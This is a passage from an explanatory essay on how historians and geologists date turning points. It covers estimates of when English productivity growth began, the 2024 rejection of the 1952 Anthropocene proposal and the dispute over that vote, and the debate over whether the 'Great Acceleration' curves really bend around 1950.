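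Estimating productivity growth from wages alone would give the wrong result in both the second and last rows. In the second row, wages rise by 62% only because labour has become scarce. In the last row, wages are no higher than at the start, even though productivity has risen by 14%. Without that rise, the twenty extra workers would have pushed wages down to about 88.

English history followed the first three rows quite closely. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages began to rise together.

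Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810. They allowed the earlier break to fall in any decade between 1550 and 1800, and found that 1600 was the most likely date. That date is far from certain, since their simplest model gives a 59% probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. Their fuller models also favour 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues say they use a single date to keep the exposition simple.

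The method depends on wages reflecting what workers produced. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay people, the model would count the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think the change was too slow to matter much, which seems plausible for 1600 but is hard to check.

### How the second acceleration shrank

The later break is much less secure than the earlier one. In the published article, Bouscasse and colleagues fixed its date at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating it. The size of the break depends heavily on how they treat land.

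In the simplest model, productivity growth jumps from 4% to 19% a decade in 1810. Adding capital to the model changes these rates to 3% and 16%, because some of the extra output came from having more buildings and machines. Also letting the importance of land fall after 1760 changes the rates to 2% and 5%. The jump in 1810 therefore shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3, although all three versions of the model use the same wage and population figures.

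England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages rose. If land was still as important as in the Middle Ages, this population growth should have pushed wages down a long way, so productivity must have grown enormously to make up the difference. If land had become less important, the extra people did less harm to wages, and a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain why wages rose.

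Evidence on energy and rents suggests that land did become less important. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed fields or forests. Energy use in England and Wales increased more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all the increase came from coal. Rents also rose only modestly after 1760, even though labour and capital were growing very rapidly. If land had still been the main bottleneck, landlords should have been able to charge far more.

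This reclassifies much of the growth from "productivity" to "structural change" without making the Industrial Revolution any smaller. The paper itself says that the choice between the two depends on how detailed a model one uses. The steam engine is responsible for a good part of the reclassified growth.

Earlier versions of the paper show how much such choices matter. The June 2021 draft chose both break dates by how well they fitted the data, and said its results supported the idea that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary. It placed its position closer to Deane and Cole than to Crafts and Harley. Slides from November 2022 and a draft from March 2023 moved the second acceleration back by fifty years and made it much weaker.

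| Version | Growth per decade after 1600 | Second acceleration | Growth per decade after it | Total rise in productivity, 1500–1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 1810 | 18% | about 440% |
| November 2022 | 3% | 1760 | 4% | not given |
| March 2023 | 3% | 1760 | 6% | about 130% |
| Published in 2025 | 2% | 1810 | 5% | 95% |

The 2023 draft sets the second break at 1760, partly because that was "a traditional date" for the start of the Industrial Revolution and partly because the figures for capital begin then. Toynbee's date is therefore an assumption in two of the four versions. Only the 1600 date is the same in all four.

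The 2023 draft also reports a check that allowed only one break in the whole record. The probabilities then had two peaks, one around 1600 and one around 1810. The years from 1570 to 1670 received 54% of the probability and the years from 1760 to 1860 received 39%. Under this restriction, growth is more likely to have begun in the seventeenth century than in the later period, but not by much.

Readers who look up the paper can easily get the wrong figures, because the National Bureau of Economic Research issued both the 2021 draft and a September 2024 revision under the same working-paper number. The revision has the 2% and 5% rates, so one person can cite the paper for growth of 18% and another for 5%.

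### Clark's flat line

The economic historian Gregory Clark measured productivity from the prices of labour, land and capital, and reached a very different result. If wages, rents and returns to capital all rise in real terms, the same inputs must be producing more. By his figures, England was no more productive around 1850 than it had been in the 1400s. If that is right, Britain was indeed rich in 1760, but it had been about as rich 300 years earlier, and Crafts and Harley's lower growth rates are little help in dating the start of growth.

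Most other evidence is against this. Bouscasse and colleagues cite Robert Allen's estimate that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark himself wrote that if the ups and downs in his series were not measurement error, they implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy. Some were errors. Bouscasse and colleagues found that a mistake in the best-known version, from 2010, had created a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and 1550s. Clark corrected it in 2016. The remaining disagreement comes from different figures for rents and returns to capital, and different ways of weighting them.

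Even Clark's work gives some support to an early start. According to Crafts and Mills, he rejects the idea of long-run growth between 1300 and 1800 but sees a slow rise in GDP per person from around 1600.

### Workers and industries

Evidence on occupations points to the same period. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimated in 2018 that the share of workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues report that Wallis, Colson and Chilosi also found that output per worker in farming, industry and services began to rise at about that time. The output finding relies on Broadberry's GDP figures, so it does not independently confirm them. The occupational finding is more valuable because it is based on what people did for a living, and it fits the high share of industrial workers that Hardy reported for 1710.

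The same question arises for individual industries in the eighteenth century. Crafts and Harley's figures suggested that rapid growth was largely confined to cotton and iron. If so, Pereira reasoned, other industries should show no break before 1800. He tested each series by trying every possible break year, measuring how much a break in that year improved the fit, and keeping the best one. Trying many years makes a good fit by chance more likely, so the improvement must be much larger than in a test of a single year chosen in advance.

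Pereira found breaks in growth rates between 1750 and 1800 in almost every industry except coal and copper. Growth in cotton yarn rose from 3.1% to 7.9% a year in 1781, and growth in iron rose from 1.7% to 8.1% in 1790. Growth also rose in linen, from 1.2% to 2.4% in 1781, and in woollen cloth, from 0.6% to 1.6% in 1773. Pereira concluded that growth was general, with cotton and iron in the lead.

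His results support Berg and Hudson's view that the change was widespread, though some of the breaks are weak evidence. The test allowed breaks very near the end of each period and placed sugar's in 1797 and malt's in 1798, so growth "after the break" in those industries covers only two or three years. Exports, cotton yarn and linen all have breaks in the slump year of 1781, so part of their acceleration was probably recovery, as with Ashton's figures. Some other changes were tiny, such as the rise in paper's growth rate from 1.4% to 1.7%.

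The results for 1800 to 1850 are more mixed. Growth sped up after the break in only 16 of 29 industries, and cotton's growth slowed sharply in the 1840s. Pereira found breaks in 1773 and 1822 in total industrial output, as measured by Crafts and Harley's index.

### Which dates survive

| What the series measures | Earlier break | Later break | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person to 1913 | 1663 | 1822 | Crafts and Mills |
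| Total GDP to 1913 | 1476 | 1781 | Crafts and Mills |
| Broadberry's estimates, extended to 2011 | 1582 | 1853 | Greasley and two co-authors |
| Productivity, mainly from wages | 1600 | 1810 (assumed) | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| Industrial output, 1750–1850 | not tested | 1773 and 1822 | Pereira |

The claim that growth started early is the best supported. Wages, output per person and occupations all suggest that something changed between about 1580 and 1670, and these kinds of evidence have largely different sources. No particular year is well supported, since Greasley's 1582 and Crafts and Mills's 1663 come from much the same data but are 81 years apart. The gap between 1600 and 1663 may be partly real, because productivity can grow for decades before incomes do if the gains go into feeding more people. The English population was still growing in the early seventeenth century and had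 stopped by about 1650, when Broadberry's figures for GDP per person begin to climb.

This gap affects which explanations of growth are possible. The Civil War broke out in 1642, so the war and the political changes that followed could have started growth if it began in 1663, but not if it began in 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues use their date of 1600 to argue that they did not. Both dates come before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which transferred much of the Crown's power to Parliament and is regarded by some economists as the origin of secure property rights and therefore of growth. The evidence against 1688 as the starting point is therefore fairly strong, while the evidence about the Civil War depends on which series one trusts.

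Total output also accelerated between about 1773 and 1781 in both Hoffmann's index and Crafts and Harley's, but by different amounts. Industrial growth more than tripled in Hoffmann's index and rose by about one percentage point in Crafts and Harley's. Output per person accelerated a generation or more later, in the 1820s if Crafts and Mills are right. This later acceleration was large in their figures and in the 2021 version of Bouscasse and colleagues' productivity estimates, but modest in the published version.

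Nobody found a break in 1760. The closest result is in Crafts and Mills's smooth trends, where growth in industrial output stays more than one standard error above zero from 1758 onwards. That date marks the crossing of a very lenient threshold rather than a break, and growth in GDP per person did not pass the same threshold for good until 1830.

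## The Anthropocene: a start date put to a vote

Historians can go on disagreeing about when the Industrial Revolution began because no committee decides the date, but geologists have committees that decide when each part of the Earth's history began. In early 2024 one of these committees voted on whether a new epoch, the Anthropocene, had started in 1952. Twelve members voted against and four in favour.

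Some of those who voted no thought 1952 was the wrong date. Others thought it was too early to declare any new epoch, or doubted that human influence on the Earth has a single start date.

### What the rules require

Geologists divide the Earth's history into periods, periods into epochs, and epochs into ages. The current period, the Quaternary, has two epochs. The Pleistocene began 2.58 million years ago and includes the ice ages, and the Holocene began about 11,700 years ago, at the end of the last cold phase. Officially we still live in the Holocene, and an Anthropocene Epoch would end it.

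Geologists define the start of an epoch by choosing one level in one section of rock, sediment or ice, which they call a "golden spike". The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Points* sets out the official procedure (stratigraphy is the study of rock layers). The level must contain a marker, such as a new fossil or a chemical change, that geologists can also find in layers of the same age around the world. Other changes should appear close to the same level, in case the main marker is missing elsewhere. The spike fixes only the start of an epoch, which ends where the next one begins.

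The spike for the Holocene lies 1,492.45 metres down a core from the Greenland ice sheet, where the proportion of heavy hydrogen in the ice changes abruptly. Geologists chose this change to mark the end of the cold phase because it is sharp and easy to match with other records, not because heavy hydrogen is important in itself.

A proposal needs a 60% majority in a subcommission of specialists and then in the commission itself, after which the executive committee of the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) has to ratify it. These votes can also change existing dates. In 1985 geologists officially set the start of the Pleistocene at 1.80 million years ago, and in 2009 they moved it to 2.58 million years ago.

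### The rival dates

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the Anthropocene in 2000. They wrote that any specific date "seems somewhat arbitrary" (quoted in Ellis 2024), but suggested the latter part of the eighteenth century. Ice cores show carbon dioxide and methane starting to rise around then, and Crutzen and Stoermer also pointed to James Watt's steam engine. Their date is close to the 1780s that Ashton and Rostow chose for the Industrial Revolution.

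The climate scientist William Ruddiman preferred a much earlier start. In 2003 he argued that farmers began raising carbon dioxide levels about 8,000 years ago by clearing forests, and methane levels about 5,000 years ago, largely by flooding fields for rice. He and several colleagues later asked why a human-dominated era should start "millennia after most forests in arable regions had been cut for agriculture". The ecologist Erle Ellis repeats their question in The Conversation.

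Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin proposed two start dates in 2015 and argued that both could satisfy the rules. The first was 1610, when carbon dioxide in Antarctic ice reached a low point. Castree (2023), in *Did the Anthropocene start in 1950—or much earlier?*, outlines their explanation for the low. European colonisation killed millions of people in the Americas, forests grew back over their fields and towns, and the new trees took carbon dioxide out of the air. The second date was 1964, when radiocarbon from nuclear tests peaked in tree rings.

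| Proposed start | Marker | Argument for it | Main difficulty under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of years ago (Ruddiman) | Slow rises in carbon dioxide and methane | Farmers had already changed the land and the air | Farming began at different times in different places |
| 1610 (Lewis and Maslin) | Dip in carbon dioxide | Colonisation joined the Old and New Worlds | The dip is small, with few other global changes alongside it |
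| Late 18th century (Crutzen and Stoermer) | Start of the modern rise in greenhouse gases | Industry began to burn fossil fuels on a large scale | The rise is too gradual to give a sharp level |
| 1952 (the working group) | Upturn in plutonium | Many human impacts grew rapidly from about 1950 | The epoch would be shorter than a human lifetime |
| 1964 (Lewis and Maslin) | Peak in radiocarbon | The peak is clear and worldwide | Much of the change it stands for had already begun |

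The rules put the two causes with the longest histories, farming and industry, at a disadvantage. If farming reached one valley 9,000 years ago and another 4,000 years ago, the lowest layer with traces of farming is 5,000 years older in the first valley, so it cannot mark the same moment in both. But fallout from the largest bomb tests reached every continent within a few years. A geologist could therefore believe that farming changed the planet far more than bomb tests did and still have to choose fallout as the marker. Supporters of the 1952 date acknowledged in Geoscientist's *Love it or hate it, the Anthropocene is here to stay* that the rules require one clear marker.

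Even this marker could give several dates. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, fallout rose sharply around the world after the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, and radiocarbon in the air peaked in the 1960s. Many of the people who later proposed 1952 had favoured 1945 in an article about ten years ago. They still had to choose between the first trace, the sharpest rise and the peak, a choice much like the one between the rows of the table for the invented growth curve.

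### Seventeen and a half centimetres of mud

The Anthropocene Working Group started in 2009 on the initiative of Philip Gibbard, who then chaired the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy. He later voted against the group's proposal. According to IUGS's *The Anthropocene*, the group grew from a small number of geoscientists to more than thirty members, including archaeologists, humanities scholars and people from the legal field.

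By 2016, 34 of 35 members of the Anthropocene Working Group agreed that the Anthropocene was geologically real, and one abstained. They agreed less about its rank. Epoch received 20.5 votes, and others preferred ranks from age, which is below epoch, to era, which is two levels above it. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the 'Anthropocene'* records that in a binding vote in 2019 the members decided, by 29 to 4, to look for a golden spike from the middle of the twentieth century.

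Ellis, a member from the start, resigned in 2023, around the time the group announced its chosen site. In an open letter, he accused the group of ignoring overwhelming evidence of earlier human impact and called its narrow definition "bad for public understanding and action on global change". He later wrote that a start date tied to nuclear fallout would confuse people about how long humans had been transforming the Earth.

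The site was Crawford Lake, a small, deep lake in Ontario. Its bottom water hardly mixes with the water above, so the mud stays undisturbed. Pale calcite settles in summer and dark organic matter in the colder months. Together they form one layer a year, which researchers can count back from the top like tree rings.

The group proposed to start the epoch 17.5 centimetres down one core, at the bottom of the dark part of the layer for 1952, where plutonium increases rapidly. Radiocarbon, heavy metals and fly ash (particles from burning coal and oil) also increase around that time, while elm pollen declines. The group named three supporting sites, in a Japanese bay, a Chinese lake and a Polish peat bog, and eight further reference sites that included corals, a cave deposit and Antarctic ice. It named the first age of the new epoch the Crawfordian.

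This took longer than the commission wanted. According to IUGS, the commission's officers were worried by 2018 that they had no report, so they asked the group to concentrate on a formal proposal and to let only its geoscientists vote on it. The group submitted the proposal in late October 2023 and asked for more time to add results from the lake, but the subcommission's members thought the evidence was already clear enough.

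### The vote and the complaint

By this time Jan Zalasiewicz, the working group's first leader, chaired the subcommission that had to judge the group's proposal. Martin Head, another member of the group, was a vice-chair. Both stepped back from running the discussion because of the possible conflict of interest, and the other vice-chair, Liping Zhou, took over with the secretary, Adele Bertini. Zhou and Bertini extended the discussion by about a month, to the end of January 2024, and opened voting on 1 February over the objections of Zalasiewicz and Head. Voting closed on 4 March.

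All accounts give 12 votes against and 4 in favour, but they differ on abstentions. Zhong (2024), in *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?*, reported two after seeing an internal announcement, while IUGS gives three. Zalasiewicz counted 16 participants, which leaves no abstentions. He and Head refused to vote and may be Zhong's two abstentions, but that does not explain the third in the IUGS figure. The proposal failed on any of these counts, because it needed 60% and got 25% of the yes and no votes, or 21% counting three abstentions.

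Zalasiewicz called the vote null and void in a formal complaint, which Common Dreams' *Scientific Leaders* (2024) reprinted. He argued that, as chair, he should have had the final say on whether to hold it. This argument looks weak because the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Statutes & Guidelines* (2017) calls the chair the leader of a subcommission but makes the secretary responsible for organising votes.

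His complaint about membership is much stronger. The statutes limit voting members to a four-year term and two extensions, or twelve years in all. Zalasiewicz said that 11 of the 16 voters had exceeded this limit, most of them well beyond it, leaving too few eligible voters for a valid ballot. IUGS insists that Zhou and Bertini kept strictly to the rules, but it doesn't address the twelve-year limit in its account of the vote.

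*Despite Official Vote, the Evidence of the Anthropocene Is Clear*, an SEJ article by critics of the decision, reports that ten of the 11 ineligible voters voted no. If the eleventh voted yes, removing them all leaves three votes for the proposal and two against, or exactly 60% in favour. That would not have made the Anthropocene official, since by Zalasiewicz's own argument five voters were not enough. But the outcome could depend heavily on who was entitled to vote, and any panel ruling on an AI milestone would do well to settle eligibility before its members have made up their minds.

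The working group took fourteen years. Under the statutes, such groups should finish within eight, although a subcommission may reconvene them.

Zalasiewicz also cited a report by the union's own commission on ethics in geology. By his account, it found that the working group had faced conflicts of interest, unreasonable demands and stricter standards than other groups, and it recommended an urgent halt to any voting. The union's president received the report on 19 January, but the subcommission's members did not see it until after the vote. At a meeting in late February, the union's executive decided not to act on most of it.

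Of the 17 subcommission chairs, 15 supported recognising the vote as valid, one abstained and one had a conflict of interest. The union approved the rejection in a letter of 20 March 2024 (IUGS 2024). According to the critics' article, Zalasiewicz and Head lost their executive posts after objecting.

### Wrong date or wrong idea?

Much of the criticism was about the date. Jan Piotrowski, a geologist on the subcommission, asked Zhong how the date accounted for early farming, the Industrial Revolution and the colonisation of the Americas and Australia. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Reject Proposal to Define the Anthropocene*, Gibbard similarly objected that the proposal implied the changes had "suddenly appeared" in his lifetime, when humans had been influencing nature for 40,000 years.

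The working group did not deny the earlier changes. In *what critics of the Anthropocene have overlooked*, Turner, Waters and colleagues (2024) reply that the group's task was to find when human influence became predominant, not when it began. The group was looking for a threshold date, while its critics mostly wanted an onset date. Both sides could therefore accept the same history of farming, industry and bombs and still disagree about whether the Anthropocene started in 1952.

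Turner and colleagues also appeal to Crutzen. They argue that he knew people had been altering the planet for millennia, and that his insight was that the Earth had recently and sharply left the stable conditions of the Holocene. This is a fair defence of a threshold, but it gives less support to 1952, because Crutzen and Stoermer originally placed theirs in the eighteenth century. The later date needs its own evidence that the important changes sped up around 1950. That evidence has to come from trends in population, energy use and many other things.

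Other critics would have rejected an epoch with any recent start date. The palaeontologist Fernanda Quaglio told the Earth science magazine Eos that "the marker is not the issue" and that eighty years is negligible in geological time. An epoch starting in 1610 would be only about 400 years long, so it would face much the same objection.

The Holocene is also very short, however. The Pleistocene lasted about 220 times as long as the Holocene has so far, and the Holocene has lasted about 160 times as long as the 72 years from 1952 to the vote. Alasdair Skelton and Kevin Noone made a similar argument in 2025, concluding that consistent standards would either admit the Anthropocene or strike out several recognised epochs, according to Stockholm University's *The case for the Anthropocene Epoch is stronger* (2025). Their conclusion is awkward for the commission but doesn't settle whether to admit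 the Anthropocene, since a geologist could agree with them and abolish the Holocene instead.

The main problem with the Anthropocene's short length is probably that it is too early to tell how long the changes since 1952 will last. Every epoch was once 72 years old, and geologists can call the Pleistocene long only because they are looking back at it. If the changes last for a million years, nobody then will think the Anthropocene too short, but if they fade within a few centuries, it will look like a brief disturbance in the Holocene.

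Renato de Almeida, a sedimentary geologist, told Eos that geologists have named their other epochs in retrospect and cannot know what will follow this one. He added that the Holocene's plants and animals are still here. Gibbard said, "Geologists don't deal with the future, just the past." Lucy Edwards, another stratigrapher, has argued that an emerging epoch is not a subject for stratigraphy because the evidence cannot be complete yet.

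This is very close to Danto's argument about 1618, but geologists, unlike the bystanders in Prague, can predict some of the consequences from physics and biology. Extinct species will not return, and part of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air for many thousands of years. In *Would Adding the Anthropocene to the Geologic Time Scale Matter?* (McCarthy, Head and colleagues, 2025), four members of the working group defend the epoch on such grounds. *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain* (Sidik, 2025) summarises their argument that the changes will be long-lived and some are irreversible, so it does not matter that little time has passed since 1952.

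That argument seems right about whether the change will leave a lasting mark. It is less convincing about how large the mark will be compared with those of other epochs, and the new unit's rank depends on that. Piotrowski accepted that our impact will remain recognisable in the rocks, but thought future generations should decide how to rank it.

### An event with no start date

Several critics want to drop the start date and treat the Anthropocene as an "event". Geologists already use this word for some large changes, such as the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. Events do not appear on the official time scale and no committee has to approve their dates, so they can begin earlier in one place than in another.

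Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*. They compare asking when the Anthropocene started to asking when the English language began. There are many possible beginnings, and a good case for several of them, but there was no exact moment. They argue that the Anthropocene's start date becomes "largely irrelevant" once it no longer needs a place on the time scale.

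They accept that human impact grew dramatically from the middle of the twentieth century, but see this as the latest intensification of a much older process. Their example is dams. The number of giant dams has risen sharply since the 1930s, but by the early 1900s people had already built hundreds of thousands of smaller ones and dammed most waterways in populated areas. A graph of giant dams alone would make the change look more sudden than a graph of all dams.

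Gibbard, Ellis and Maslin are among the authors, and Ruddiman had signed an earlier paper that also favoured calling the Anthropocene an event. Maslin had previously helped to propose 1610 and 1964 as start dates. He and Ruddiman, two of the scientists most closely associated with rival start dates, both ended up supporting a proposal without one.

Turner and colleagues reply that supporters of the event illustrate it with a diagram that has a time axis but no vertical axis for the size of each change. The diagram shows farming, mining and industry one after another, with only some shading to suggest that the recent changes are larger. When Turner and colleagues plot greenhouse gases and temperature over the past 30,000 years, the recent upturn is obvious. They consider the event a valid idea, but say it covers about 50,000 years and needs a different name, such as "Anthropolithic".

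Edgeworth and colleagues deny that their event has a fixed length, whether 50,000 years or any other. They say that an event is something that happens and should not be confused with the period in which it happens.

The comparison with English is a good one, but it also supports having a dividing line. Linguists cannot name the day English began, yet they still divide it into Old, Middle and Modern English, with approximate dates, because they need to say which texts they are comparing. Researchers who want to compare the Earth before and after human domination need a dividing line too. Defining the Anthropocene as an event does not give them one, though it avoids pretending that a gradual change happened in a single year. The event and the dated epoch could easily coexist under different names, and much of the quarrel is about which one keeps "Anthropocene".

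### After the rejection

The working group's members have continued without official status. In 2024, Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues argued in *What should the Anthropocene mean?* that the idea of a mid-twentieth-century transition remains useful in many fields even without a formal definition. In 2025, Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues went further in *Reply to Edgeworth et al. (2024)*, calling the Anthropocene "de facto a new epoch".

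Some arguments for the epoch have little to do with geology. AGU's *Commentaries and the importance of the Anthropocene* (2025) describes one researcher's view that a recognised epoch would help unite humanity against climate change. This may be true, but the argument supports some stratigraphers' complaint that the proposal politicises geology. McCarthy and colleagues answer that ignoring data to preserve the status quo is just as political.

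In September 2026, Nature Reviews Earth & Environment published papers from both sides. Jung (2026) reports in *'인류세' 시작은 1952년…인간활동이 지구 대변화 주범이었다* that Zalasiewicz, the historians Julia Adeney Thomas and Jürgen Renn and others again proposed 1952. They want a common date so that researchers and policymakers in different fields can make the same comparisons. This aim is more modest than a golden spike and doesn't need a committee's approval, but it does require enough people to find the date convenient.

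News reports in October described a review of geological evidence for a mid-century change at 12 sites on five continents (Green Savers, *Vestígios da atividade humana estão registados na geologia da Terra desde 1950*, 2026). The 2023 submission also had 12 sites, counting Crawford Lake, so the review probably relies on much of the same evidence. That evidence was never the main point of dispute. Edgeworth and colleagues themselves stress that the subcommission rejected a particular epoch with a particular start date, not the record of human impact.

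The argument over the vote has also resumed. On 1 October 2026, in the journal Earth's Future, Renn, Christoph Rosol and two co-authors called for an independent inquiry and the release of unpublished documents. Blizovsky (2026), in *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש*, reports that scientists involved in the decision maintain that the process was proper. Renn is not neutral, since he has just co-written a paper in favour of 1952, but releasing the documents would let other people judge the process.

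The rejection stands for now, though supporters can try again. McCarthy and colleagues dispute reports that nobody may reopen the matter for ten years. They appear to be right, because the ten-year ban in the published procedure protects newly ratified units from changes, and the commission never ratified this one. A new proposal would have to go through every stage of discussion and voting from the beginning.

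## The Great Acceleration: whether the curves bend around 1950

Supporters of a 1952 start for the Anthropocene argue that human activity and its effects on the Earth sped up sharply at about that time, a change they call the Great Acceleration. Their best-known evidence is a set of 24 graphs, many of which look nearly flat for most of two centuries and then rise steeply. But anything that grows at a steady percentage for long enough looks like this, so the shape alone does not establish that anything changed around 1950.

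### A surprise in 24 graphs

The graphs came from the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a research programme on global environmental change. Between 1999 and 2003, a team led by the Earth scientist Will Steffen pulled together a decade of its work. Crutzen had just proposed the Anthropocene, with a start in the late eighteenth century, so the team began its graphs in 1750 to include the Industrial Revolution. In *The trajectory of the Anthropocene*, Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues (2015) recall that they expected human influence to grow from then on, but did not expect the dramatic change after 1950. Historians were less surprised, and Christian Pfister had written about a "1950s syndrome" in Europe in 1992.

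The team published the graphs in 2004, and the name followed a year later. In June 2005 Steffen chaired a working group at a Dahlem conference in Berlin on the history of people and their environment. Crutzen and the historian J. R. McNeill took part. Head, Steffen and colleagues write in *The Great Acceleration is real and provides a quantitative basis* that McNeill suggested "the Great Acceleration" in homage to *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi's 1944 book about how production, politics and law changed together in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In 2007 Kathy Hibbard and several co-authors used the term in the conference volume, and Steffen, Crutzen and McNeill used it in a journal article.

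Half the graphs describe human activity and half describe the state of the Earth. The 2015 version extends them to 2010 and replaces the graph of the number of McDonald's restaurants with one of energy use.

| Human activity | State of the Earth |
|---|---|
| Population | Carbon dioxide in the air |
| Economic output | Nitrous oxide in the air |
| Foreign direct investment | Methane in the air |
| Urban population | Ozone loss over Antarctica |
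| Energy use | Surface temperature |
| Fertiliser use | Ocean acidity |
| Large dams | Marine fish catch |
| Water use | Farmed shrimp |
| Paper production | Nitrogen reaching the coasts |
| New motor vehicles | Loss of tropical forest |
| Telephones | Share of land used for farming |
| International tourism | Decline of wild species on land |

The world had 1.6 billion people in 1900, 2.5 billion in 1950 and 7.3 billion in 2015. They used 41, 100 and 514 exajoules of energy in those years (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Methane in the air rose from 801 parts per billion in 1850 to 1,162 in 1950 and 1,858 in 2018.

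Steffen gradually came to favor the later start date. In 2007 he, Crutzen and McNeill divided the Anthropocene into stages and made the Great Acceleration the second. As late as 2011 he and others used a start around 1800, according to *Before the Great Acceleration* (Davies, 2025). By 2015 Steffen and his co-authors considered the beginning of the Great Acceleration "by far the most convincing" candidate, in effect replacing an onset date with a threshold date. They still thought coal and steam had mattered enormously, but found little evidence of large shifts before 1950 in how the Earth as a whole worked.

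### Why steady growth looks like a take-off

When something grows at a constant percentage rate, its line on an ordinary graph appears to bend upward at a date that depends on where the graph ends. Suppose something grows by exactly 3% a year from 1750 to 2010, ending about 2,200 times as large as it began. The line does not reach a tenth of its final height until about 1932, and more than four fifths of the rise comes after 1950. Most people would probably say that it took off in the middle of the twentieth century. If the graph stopped in 1910, the line would pass a tenth of its final height in about 1832, and the same people would see a nineteenth-century take-off.

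A logarithmic scale avoids this problem, because the line bends upwards only if the growth rate rises. Comparing growth rates directly also avoids it, and the table does so for five sets of figures from Head and colleagues. Copper and cement are not among the 24 indicators, but their graphs have much the same shape.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2015 | Growth 1900–1950, % a year | Growth 1950–2015, % a year |
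|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 1,643 | 2,499 | 7,349 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Energy use (exajoules) | 41 | 100 | 514 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Copper (million tonnes) | 0.50 | 2.38 | 19.10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Dams | 1,587 | 7,361 | 50,346 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Cement (million tonnes) | 5 | 130 | 4,180 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Energy use grew faster after 1950. It multiplied by 2.44 in the fifty years to 1950, or 1.8% a year, and by 5.14 in the next sixty-five, or 2.6% a year. But at the old rate it would have reached about 319 exajoules by 2015, so a little over half of the increase between 1950 and 2015 would have happened without any acceleration.

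Population also passes the test, by a wider margin. Copper and dams grew at almost the same rate before and after 1950. Cement's growth rate fell, even though annual production rose by about 62 million tonnes a year after 1950, compared with 2.5 million before.

Dividing the periods at 1950 also makes later growth look stronger by comparison, because the earlier period contains two world wars and the Depression. Davies notes that at the end of the Second World War French output had fallen back to its 1891 level and West German output to its 1908 level, so some of the growth that followed was recovery.

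Many of the graphs can't show whether the curve bends around 1950. At least eight of the 24 have no data before about 1950: foreign investment, paper, vehicles, telephones, tourism, ozone, fish and shrimp. On an axis that starts in 1750, a line that begins in 1950 and rises looks like a take-off, whatever happened earlier. The population figures before 1950 come from a model, and the energy figures before 1850 are extrapolated from population. A change of pace at either date could be partly due to the change in how the figures were produced.

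Some of the graphs with longer records bend at other times, or flatten instead of steepening. Farmland began to expand more slowly from about 1950. The fastest warming started around 1970. Head and colleagues attribute this timing partly to post-war air pollution, which reflected sunlight and hid the effect of carbon dioxide until clean-air laws came in. Steffen and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp mid-century acceleration is not equally clear in all the Earth graphs.

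### The Great Deceleration

They had been less cautious in their 2004 book, where they claimed that sharp changes in slope occurred around the 1950s "in each case". Ron Nielsen, a retired nuclear physicist in Canberra, checked this claim in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018). He calculated the growth rate of each series, fitted a simple line to it, and worked out the growth curve that line implied. He then looked for a jump to a faster curve around 1950.

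Nielsen found no lasting jump around 1950 in any of the 11 purely human series that went back far enough. Population growth got a brief boost around then and began to slow in 1963. Many of the other series shifted to slower growth in the second half of the century, which he called the "Great Deceleration". He published a peer-reviewed version of the argument as *The Great Deceleration and proposed alternative interpretation of the Anthropocene* (Nielsen 2021).

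Much of this depends on hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity's percentage growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. The formula is S = 1/(a − kt), where S is the size, t is the year, and a and k are constants. The growth rate is k times S. With the constants Nielsen fitted to energy use before 1950, growth is about 0.8% a year in 1850, 1.2% in 1900 and 3.3% in 1950. The growth rate more than quadruples in a century, yet no single year marks the beginning of the fast part. If the world really followed such a curve, it would be a mistake to look for the year it bent.

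But a hyperbolic curve cannot continue for long. In Nielsen's formula for energy use, a − kt reaches zero in about 1980, when the world would be using an infinite amount of energy. His formula for world output gives almost the same year. Both series had to fall below their curves before then, so we learn little from the fact that they did. Nielsen also uses "deceleration" to mean only that the percentage growth rate stopped rising or began to fall. Most of these quantities kept growing, some of them quickly.

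Nielsen did find sudden accelerations in carbon dioxide and ocean acidity, both in about 1965, but set them aside because they include natural components. This seems too quick, because a sudden rise in carbon dioxide is very unlikely to be natural when natural levels had been fairly stable for thousands of years. Changes in the air and the oceans also matter more to the case for a new epoch than changes in tourism do.

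In a later paper, *Towards a better understanding of the Anthropocene*, Nielsen (2023) looked at how much rock and soil people move through mining, building and dredging. The growth rate rose until about 1950 and then fell, so 1950 is a turning point, but it marks the peak growth rate rather than a sudden takeoff.

### Speed and size

Head and colleagues, who include Steffen and McNeill, replied to Nielsen in 2022 that "acceleration" had always been a metaphor for great changes, not a mathematical claim. They accepted that "rapid increase" would be more descriptive but thought it was too late to change the name. They conceded quite a lot, given how the 2004 book had described the slopes.

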